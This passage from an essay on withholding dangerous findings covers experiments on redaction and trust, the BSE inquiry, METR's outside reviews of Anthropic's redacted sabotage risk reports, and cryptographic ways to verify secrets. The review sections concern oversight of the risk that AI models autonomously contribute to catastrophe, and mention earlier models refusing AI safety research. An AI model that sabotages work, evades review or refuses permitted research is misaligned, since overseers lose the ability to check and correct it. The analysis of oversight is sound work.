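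In both studies, people who read redacted documents were no more suspicious than people who read recipes, and in the second they were less suspicious. This favours releasing a redacted report over withholding it entirely, but the comparison is imperfect. The people who read recipes did not know that there were any documents, whereas critics of a real agency may know that it is refusing to release a report.

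The participants were also unusually young, with nearly half under 30 and only 3–4% aged 60 or older. They read about a single air crash, and the researchers had just reminded them of a well-known conspiracy theory about it. A redacted report on an obscure dam might cause much less suspicion, because most readers wouldn't know of a rival account that the redactions could seem to support.

The redactions in the study did not remove any text. Nyhan and colleagues thought this made their estimate a likely lower bound, since real redactions also remove information that might have persuaded people. That is reasonable when the missing text supports the official account, but when the text contradicts it, readers are right to become suspicious. The researchers acknowledged that governments sometimes redact documents to hide damaging information, and they deliberately chose a case without credible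 evidence of wrongdoing.

*Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* describes a separate survey experiment that compared how people reacted to different government justifications for negotiating with other countries in secret. People generally disliked secrecy, but accepted it more readily if the talks involved sensitive information or if secrecy made an agreement more likely. They were less willing to accept it as a way to avoid criticism at home. This ranking resembles the one in the American classification order.

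### Secrecy as a sign of quality

Secrecy can also make information seem higher in quality. In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) found that people use secrecy as a rule of thumb for judging the quality of foreign policy information. In one experiment, people making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave more weight to secret information than to public information.

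In one experiment, people read two real policy papers from 1995 about whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between other countries. The State Department and the National Security Council had each written one, arguing opposite sides. The researchers randomly chose which paper to describe as previously classified. Most people thought the "classified" paper was more accurate and better reasoned, according to the researchers' account, which Schneier quotes in *Secret Information Is More Trusted*.

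These results are compatible with Nyhan's. The people who read the fighter jet papers could see every word and were judging how good the information was, while Nyhan's participants saw gaps and were judging whether the government was honest. Someone could easily believe both that officials have excellent secret evidence and that they are hiding it for bad reasons.

Governments keep some of their best intelligence secret, so a reader who knows nothing else might sensibly treat classification as a weak sign of quality. In the experiment, though, the label was unrelated to which paper was better, and people could have relied on the text itself. The researchers concluded in The New York Times that people inflate the value of secret information simply because it is secret.

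Expert panels could also give secret information too much weight. The biosecurity board heard a classified briefing before its second vote on the bird flu papers. If its members relied on the briefing too heavily, no outside scientist could have corrected them.

Officials can also gain public support by revealing part of a secret. *Unnamed but Reassuring (2024)* uses two survey experiments to argue that when unnamed officials talk about military action, they can increase support for using force, because people infer that the policy is succeeding. An anonymous briefing about a secret risk assessment might have a similar effect. Outsiders would have no document to check it against, and the officials would risk little unless events proved them wrong.

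### Candour about vaccines

During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities had to decide how frankly to discuss the drawbacks of new vaccines. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) reported experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. They compared vague messages with transparent ones that disclosed either good or bad features of a vaccine.

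Transparency about a vaccine's bad features could make people less willing to be vaccinated, but it increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust and led more people to endorse conspiracy theories.

Candour may make people less likely to act as an authority wants today, but the authority will probably need their trust again. *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, from Aarhus University, made this case in 2021, citing further rounds of vaccination and the next health crisis. An expert body that issues many warnings is in a similar position. It may be worthwhile for the body to lose some readers' agreement with one report if more of them believe the next.

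In December 2020, Stedtnitz and colleagues tested how disclosing uncertainty affected 2,165 people's confidence in an imaginary vaccine. Some participants saw a range of uncertainty around the figures for its safety and effectiveness. This did not make them doubt the figures or want the vaccine less. When the researchers then announced results that were worse than expected but still within the range, the earlier warning partly protected people's confidence in the vaccine.

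Candour does not always reduce agreement, and it may work best on people with doubts. In a British trial from April 2021, summarised by the Harvard School of Public Health, people found a balanced message about COVID-19 vaccines no less trustworthy than one written to persuade. Those who were initially neutral or negative found the balanced message slightly more trustworthy. A second study, about nuclear power, had similar results.

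Doubters also complain about missing information when researchers ask them. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic on vaccine-hesitant people's perception of vaccines* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about the COVID-19 vaccines, 265 of whom said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of the 265 felt that key information was missing, such as the vaccine's harms or the size of its benefit. But 91% blamed messages they could not understand, so releasing more pages would not have satisfied most of them. The survey relied on people's own explanations of why they had become more sceptical, which are often unreliable.

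Being candid means describing uncertainty accurately, and an authority can mislead people by exaggerating it. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its information on vaccines and autism to emphasise uncertainty, although the research is fairly clear. The University of Copenhagen (2026) described an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read different versions of that information. Even subtle changes in wording significantly affected how people saw both vaccines and the authorities.

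The vaccine studies give an expert body good reason to be frank about how serious a dangerous finding is and how certain it is. They are much weaker evidence for publishing details that an attacker could use, because a list of side effects can't be turned into a weapon. The health authorities could be completely open without the risk that worried the biosecurity board.

### Reassurance about BSE

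In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the British government repeatedly told people that beef was safe during an outbreak of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. This fatal brain disease had spread through cattle feed containing recycled animal protein. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught the disease. By the time a public inquiry reported in 2000, more than 80 people, most of them young, had died or were thought to be dying from the human form.

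The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) concluded that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials believed the risk to people was remote, and they were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry also found that the agriculture ministry did not have a policy of favouring farmers over consumers. But it called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. When the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people, the public felt betrayed and lost confidence in what the government said about risk.

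Experts at first thought that BSE would behave like scrapie, a similar disease of sheep. Later research cast doubt on this. The BSE Inquiry found that the government did not conceal that research, but the government also did not tell the public that the disease now seemed more likely to be able to infect people. Specialists could have noticed the change by following the research, but shoppers had only the official statements to go by.

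Some of those statements were true only under a condition that officials left out. Officials meant that beef was safe if slaughterhouses and others followed the precautions the government had introduced in case BSE could infect people. Without that condition, the public took the statements to mean that BSE could not infect people at all. One more sentence would have corrected that impression without giving anyone a way to cause harm.

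The inquiry also found that nobody had told the people carrying out the precautions about the possible risk to humans, and that a widespread belief that BSE did not threaten human life had affected how rigorously they applied the measures. A slaughterhouse worker who thinks a rule protects only cattle has less reason to follow it carefully. The government's reassurance, which was meant to keep the risk in proportion, may therefore have increased it.

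Roy Anderson, an epidemiologist at the University of Oxford, complained more directly about secrecy. He told the inquiry that the government's Central Veterinary Laboratory had refused several times between 1989 and 1991 to let his team use its data on the spread of BSE among cattle. He thought the official predictions were too optimistic and based on limited methods. According to *'Too secret...too late'* in Times Higher Education, he blamed the laboratory's secretive and "amateur" approach for a six-year delay in tackling the crisis. Anderson was a rival expert whose offers of help the government had turned down, and his estimate of the delay was an accusation, not a finding of the inquiry. Still, the access he wanted would have let someone outside the laboratory check its predictions.

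The Foundation for Science and Technology (2001) reported a discussion of the inquiry in which participants described anger in France that Britain had kept exporting meat and bone meal after identifying it as a possible carrier of BSE. Strictly speaking, the exporters had done nothing wrong, because they had not sold it as cattle feed, but the participants thought Britain should have given plainer warnings.

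In response to the BSE inquiry, Sir John Krebs, chairman of Britain's new Food Standards Agency, said that "secrecy, and the reluctance to trust the public" had dogged the effort against the disease. He pledged that the agency would never again withhold vital information on food safety risks, Just Food reported. His summary was harsher than the inquiry's conclusions, which emphasized misplaced reassurance more than hidden facts.

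The inquiry could not determine how much trust the government would have kept by being franker. News that people were dying from eating beef would have shaken confidence whatever officials had said beforehand. The vaccine experiments make the inquiry's explanation more believable, since vague reassurance lowered trust in them too. But participants in the same 2001 discussion heard that, according to social science research, openness was necessary but not sufficient to gain people's trust.

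### Visible and invisible omissions in AI reports

The experiments on redaction, secrecy and candour dealt with an air crash, foreign policy and vaccines, so applying their results to AI testing involves some guesswork. Readers who notice a gap in an AI company's safety report may suspect that the company is hiding a danger, or that it is hinting at one to make its product seem powerful. If secrecy makes information look better, a redaction could improve the company's reputation for advanced technology while damaging its reputation for honesty.

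Many omissions from AI reports also leave no mark in the text, unlike Nyhan's black boxes. If visible redactions make readers suspicious, a company that marks its cuts will look worse at first than one that leaves them unmarked. California's rule on justifying redactions could therefore put the more honest company at a disadvantage.

The BSE case suggests that a company that withholds findings may eventually lose more public trust than one that discloses them. But the British public learned what officials had left out only because people fell ill and the government had to make an announcement. A company whose omission is never discovered loses no trust, so the threat of losing it is a weaker deterrent when discovery is unlikely.

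Researchers could test fairly cheaply how withholding findings affects trust. They could give one group a complete AI safety report, a second group the same report with marked redactions, a third group the report with marked redactions and the reasons for them, and a fourth group a version shortened without notice. They could measure how much each group trusted the company, then show everyone the missing passages and measure again. The second measurement matters most because it would show whether marking a cut in advance protects trust once readers see what was missing.

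## Ways to check a withheld finding without publishing it

Readers cannot tell whether a gap in a report protects them or the publisher, but the publisher can let someone else check. It can show the full text to an outside reviewer or give fuller versions to selected readers. It can also use cryptography to prove some things about the text without showing it to anyone. And it can set a date for reconsidering its decision, so that a finding does not stay secret merely because everyone has forgotten it.

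### An outside reviewer who reads everything

Since 2025 Anthropic has let METR read the full text of its sabotage risk reports. In these reports the company estimates the risk that its own models, acting autonomously, will contribute to a catastrophe. METR then tells the public what it thinks of the redactions, without repeating what they hide. It applies four tests:

- **Scope:** what kind of information the company removed, and how much.
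- **Justification:** whether METR agrees with the reasons the company has given publicly.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether any missing passage bears on a point where METR disagrees with the company.

Suppose the water regulator approved a dosing controller and, two years later, deletes its name from a report "for public safety". A reviewer using these tests would find that the deletion was small in scope. She would call the justification true but incomplete, because publishing the name would also embarrass the regulator. She might decide that the balance was wrong, since other utilities with the same controller need to know. The resident could read her conclusions, though he could not have reached any of them from the public version.

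METR's materiality test is narrower than its name suggests. Deleting the controller's name is not material if the reviewer agrees with everything the engineers concluded, even though the name matters a great deal to other utilities.

METR found five redactions, each marked with a footnote, in the early 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of them "intellectual property protection" and one "public safety reasons". METR corrected the label on one of the four because the passage was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It also thought that the safety label should have mentioned operational security. METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, but it thought the company could have released part of one with little harm. The redacted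 text had not greatly influenced METR's own conclusions.

The corrected labels matter because nobody has to compare the justifications required by California's SB 53 with the missing text. METR did so here because Anthropic invited it to.

METR had first used the four tests in October 2025, on a pilot report about two earlier models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had removed small amounts of technical detail about how it filtered training data, how it trained its models and how they differed from one another. Anthropic said it did this to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information, and METR accepted both reasons. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred, so readers could be fairly sure that nothing was missing from the rest of the text.

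One group of redactions in the pilot was material. Anthropic had removed its evidence that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and METR's view of the risk depended partly on that evidence. METR asked for a summary, and in the final version readers learned that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of how much more "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method) it had used to train the newer model. Readers did not see the estimate itself, but they knew what kind of evidence METR had relied on.

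METR accepted almost every cut in both reports. Anthropic may have redacted carefully, or METR may have been lenient with a company whose cooperation it needs. The corrected labels and the extra summary suggest that METR read the passages critically, but both are minor, and readers cannot independently judge how strict it was.

Anthropic could also veto the Opus 4.6 review entirely. A company that can veto reviews can let only the favourable ones appear. This veto was less dangerous than the silent exit in METR's Frontier Risk Report because Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people could have asked why if it had never appeared. METR said it wanted future companies to be able to redact its reviews but not veto them.

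Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication. METR rephrased one minor criticism to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed its training between models, and disclosed the rewording. METR (2026) published two versions of its review and recommended the first, which covers Anthropic's original draft. The second covers the draft that Anthropic revised after reading METR's criticisms. In it, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones in response to the revisions. Publishing both versions let readers see which problems Anthropic had fixed only after METR pointed them out.

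### What the four tests miss

A reviewer who examines redactions can miss information that the company never put in the report. During the Opus 4.6 review, METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and some of the private answers changed its mind. For example, METR had wanted to know why the new model refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic explained this privately, and METR withdrew the criticism. Readers learned that an explanation existed but not what it was. METR said it had not reviewed whether each of these omissions was justified.

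A company can also word its public version differently without redacting anything. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026 and gave METR a private version. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

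The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But "not yet" suggests a figure well below two, and the private version put it close to two. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The British government's statements about beef had a similar fault, because officials had left out the condition that made them true. A reviewer can catch this only by comparing both versions in full, not just the marked gaps.

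Reviewers can also find ordinary mistakes. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic summarised a staff survey about how useful its model was for research. METR noticed that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

### When the company redacts the reviewer

METR published its review of the August report on 5 November 2026. On the same day it released a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time METR wrote the main report itself, and Anthropic decided what to remove from it.

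METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave it internal test scores for unreleased models, data on training and about 15 interviews with staff. In a few cases, the company withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share even with METR. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but that the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

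METR could publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR could disclose what access it had received, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

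| | Pilot review, October 2025 | Opus 4.6 review, March 2026 | Acceleration assessment, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose text Anthropic cut | Its own | Its own, plus one rephrased point in METR's review | METR's |
| Amount removed | Small technical details | Five passages | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Anthropic's reasons | Misuse and commercial sensitivity | Intellectual property and public safety | The information could speed up other AI developers |
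| Importance to METR's conclusions | One group of cuts was material | Little influence | Some key findings depended on the missing evidence |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR acknowledged the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. That is a lot to ask, because researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the hidden evidence, and a rival expert might read it differently. In the Opus 4.6 review, readers could at least follow most of Anthropic's argument without the five missing passages.

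Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He also said the information was commercially sensitive.

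The safety argument is reasonable, since a method that speeds up AI research could spread quickly once published. Withholding such a method also protects Anthropic from its competitors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. METR could help readers weigh the two reasons by sorting the withheld passages into those that would be dangerous for anyone to have and those that would mainly help a rival company.

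### Separate versions for vetted readers

An outside reviewer gives the public her opinion of a finding, but other people may need the finding itself. A publisher can write several versions of a report, each with as much detail as its readers need.

American government auditors routinely share sensitive findings with officials while withholding them from the public. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examines something like airport security, it may send a full report to the agency and to congressional committees and later publish a shorter version. The public version normally explains what kind of information is missing and that GAO used the same objectives and methods for both. GAO's standards for government auditors require them to disclose that they have left something out and why. Auditors must also consider whether the omission could distort the results or conceal improper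 conduct, and reword the public text if readers might otherwise draw the wrong conclusion. Under that requirement, Anthropic might have had to reword its phrase "not yet by a factor of 2".

However, the agency under audit usually tells the auditors which details are sensitive. This gives the agency some of the power that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had over the spent-fuel report, though GAO works for Congress and is in a better position to argue.

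In the water example, the regulator could divide the report among four groups of readers.

| Reader | What the reader receives |
|---|---|
| Public | The conclusion, the severity and a description of what is missing |
| Other utilities | All of that, plus the name of the controller |
| The plants' operator | The full report |
| A vetted rival engineer | The full report, which she can read but not copy |

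The largest groups should get only material whose leak the regulator could tolerate. If each reader independently has a 1% chance of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak among n readers is 1 − 0.99^n. That is about 10% for ten readers, 63% for a hundred and over 99% for five hundred. The regulator might keep the method secret if it shows it to only ten people. If it sends the controller's name to five hundred utilities, it should assume that the name will get out and that the secret version only gives them time to start repairs first.

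Separate versions let more people act on a finding, and they let the few who read the fuller version check whether the public one is fair. The value of that check depends on what those readers can say afterwards. In 2011 Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, two members of the Senate Intelligence Committee who had read the secret material, warned that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of a surveillance law, and that the public would be shocked to learn of it. They could not say what the interpretation was, so voters could do little with their objection. Most Americans found out only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the government was collecting telephone records in bulk.

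A publisher could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on a few statements that vetted readers may always make. The rival engineer might be free to say that she thinks the public version is misleading, that the evidence does not support the stated severity, or that she has no objection. None of these statements would help an attacker much. If the regulator could veto them, other people would gain little from her access.

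The publisher also has to set up the vetting before it has a finding to distribute. HHS tried to create a vetting system for the bird flu papers after the journals had received them, and gave up. Even an established system can favour insiders, because a researcher with a famous employer is easier to vet than an independent critic or a small foreign laboratory.

### Committing to a finding before revealing it

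An expert body that withholds a finding may want to prove later that it had the finding at the time. Scientists once used anagrams for this. In 1676 Robert Hooke published a string of scrambled letters, and two years later he revealed that they spelled out his law of how springs stretch, in Latin. Anagrams hide a finding poorly, as Charles Hoskinson's scrambled title for the lattice paper showed.

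A cryptographic commitment does the same job much better. It uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. One widely used function, SHA-256, produces a string usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the text gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string or to find two texts that produce the same one.

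1. The body writes down its finding in full.
2. It generates a long random string and attaches it to the text.
3. It runs the text and the string through the hash function and publishes the 64-character result, somewhere that fixes the date.
4. It keeps the text and the random string secret.
5. When secrecy ends, it publishes both. Anyone can run them through the same function and compare the result with the one published earlier.

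The random string prevents guessing. Suppose the regulator committed to the sentence "The flaw is in controller X at plants A, B and C" without adding a random string. If there are 40 controllers on the market and 11 plants, an attacker who guessed the form of the sentence would have to try each controller with each of the 165 possible groups of three plants. A laptop could test all 6,600 sentences in less than a second. With a random string of 256 bits, the attacker would also have to guess one of about 10^77 possible strings.

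Before the finding is published, the public can learn from the hash only that some text exists. Afterwards, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the body had written that exact text by the date of the hash and has not changed it since. A match does not show that the finding is true, because a regulator could also have hashed a mistaken report.

A body could also cheat by making several commitments and revealing only the one that turns out to be right. For example, a forecaster can be sure of having one correct answer to three yes-or-no questions by committing to eight separate texts, one for each possible combination of answers. An honest body would number its commitments in a public list and promise to reveal all of them, which would also stop it from quietly withholding an embarrassing one.

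A lost random string has the same effect as a refusal to reveal, because nobody can verify the text without it. The body could leave a copy of the string with a court or a university. It could also publish hashes from two unrelated functions, in case somebody later breaks one of them.

Commitments would suit evaluators who write a private report before negotiating the public one. An evaluator in METR's position could publish a hash of its full report before the company starts redacting. If the company released the report or Congress obtained it years later, readers could confirm that they had the original text and see what the company had removed. Thezvi has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full acceleration report. A published hash would settle any dispute over which draft Congress had received.

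The body can also reveal its finding in stages. The water regulator could commit separately to each of the six parts of its report, using a different random string for each. It could open the severity next month and the method in five years. A resident would then know that the regulator had not changed its estimate of the danger after seeing how the repairs went.

An academic cryptographer who rediscovered a weakness that AI companies were withholding could use a commitment too. She could establish that she had found it independently, without helping attackers or waiting for anyone's permission. But if she published the hash under her own name the week after the NSA's warning, people might guess what it was about.

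### Proving a result without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a claim is true while keeping the evidence for it secret. It works only for claims that can be stated exactly in mathematical terms. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have known how to construct such a proof, under standard assumptions, for any claim that a computer could check quickly if it had the evidence.

As a small example, suppose a company wants to convince an outsider that it knows a secret number x, without revealing it, such that 2^x leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. (The answer is 7, since 2^7 is 128, or 5 × 23 + 13.)

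1. The company picks a random number, say 4, and keeps it secret. It sends the outsider the remainder of 2^4, which is 16.
2. The outsider picks a random challenge from 0 to 10, say 3.
3. The company multiplies the challenge by x and adds its random number: 3 × 7 + 4 = 25. The remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so it can subtract 22 and send 3.
4. The outsider checks that 2^3 leaves the same remainder as 16 × 13^3. Both leave 8, so the company has passed.

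The outsider has learned almost nothing about x, because a different random number would have produced a different answer to the same challenge. But a company that did not know x could prepare a correct answer to at most one of the eleven possible challenges. Its chance of passing once by luck is at most 1 in 11, and its chance of passing ten times in a row is about 1 in 26 billion. Real systems use enormous numbers, so nobody can find x by trying every possibility.

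The outsider has to choose the challenge after the company has sent its first number. In practice, the company can use a hash of that number as the challenge, because it cannot control what the hash will be. It can then publish a single proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the company.

OpenAI and Anthropic could have used a related method for some kinds of cryptographic weakness. Suppose, for example, that a company could break the P-256 curve. Independent cryptographers could randomly generate a public key whose private key nobody knew, then ask the company to sign a message under that key. A valid signature would show that the company had broken the key or found some other way to forge signatures, without revealing how. Readers would no longer have to take the word of officials and companies that the discovery was real.

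Such a demonstration would reveal the affected algorithm, which the companies and governments declined to name in December 2026. It would also require the company to carry out the attack. If the weakness made it possible to break a key, but doing so still cost several billion dollars, nobody would pay for a demonstration. The company could break a smaller key instead, but outsiders would then have to trust its estimate of how the cost grows with key size.

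For a software flaw, a company could prove that it has an input that makes a particular version of a program do something forbidden. DARPA, the American defence research agency, has funded work on proofs of this kind. The proof's value depends on how "forbidden" is defined. In the water example, an engineer might prove that her commands make the controller's software request a dangerous dose, even though a mechanical valve in the real plant would prevent it.

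Many expert findings do not fit the method. No calculation can prove that a virus spreads between ferrets, because somebody has to do the experiment and report it honestly. A claim that a threat is "significant" has no exact mathematical form. An evaluator could in principle prove that a jailbreak makes a given AI model produce text that an automatic checker rates as harmful. But proving every step of a large model's calculation takes a very large amount of computation, and the checker's rating could be wrong.

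A successful proof can be an information hazard. Bostrom's point that showing something is possible encourages others to try it applies fully here, because a proof removes their doubt. A government that wants attackers to remain unsure whether a weakness is real would have a reason to avoid proving it, even though defenders might work faster if they were certain.

### A fixed date for reconsidering secrecy

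A dangerous finding can be harmless two years later if the owners have repaired the flaw or somebody else has published it. It may still stay secret if nobody has to review the decision to withhold it.

Under Executive Order 13526, an American official who classifies information must set a date or event for declassifying it. If the official cannot identify an earlier date, the default is ten years, or up to 25 years if the information is sensitive enough. Under rules published in 2017, the government also reconsiders every year whether to disclose each software flaw it has discovered and kept secret. Private security researchers usually disclose flaws much sooner. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix one before publishing the details.

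The right review interval depends on how quickly someone else might find the flaw. Under the exposure model, the chance of rediscovery reaches 25% after about 0.29/r years, where r is the yearly rediscovery rate. A body that wants to review its decision before then has about 17 months at a rate of 0.2 per year, and three and a half months at a rate of 1 per year. At the higher rate, a default review after ten years would come far too late.

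The public sees the date in advance, so when it arrives, a legislator or journalist can ask what happened. Someone has to make the decision again with newer information, though this does not show whether the original decision was right. If DHS had been required to justify the grid report's classification every year, officials would have had to give a reason in 2009, 2010 and 2011, and the academies might have learned which pages were the problem.

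Officials can turn a review into a formality by renewing the secrecy each time without reading the document. The person who made the original decision has little reason to reverse it, particularly if the finding would embarrass her. A stronger rule would make release automatic unless a different official signed a new explanation for keeping the finding secret. A busy office could then miss the deadline and publish something that still helps attackers, but the body could reduce this risk by warning the affected owners a few months before the date.

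The body can attach a date to any of the other checks. An outside reviewer could reread the redacted passages after a year and report whether the reasons still applied. A company could publish a hash of the withheld text now and promise to release the text, or explain why not, on a particular day. McCandlish said Anthropic was still assessing the pros and cons of its redactions to METR's acceleration report, but his statement included no date for a decision. Competitors may discover many of the same methods within a year, which would make the argument about giving them a roadmap much weaker.
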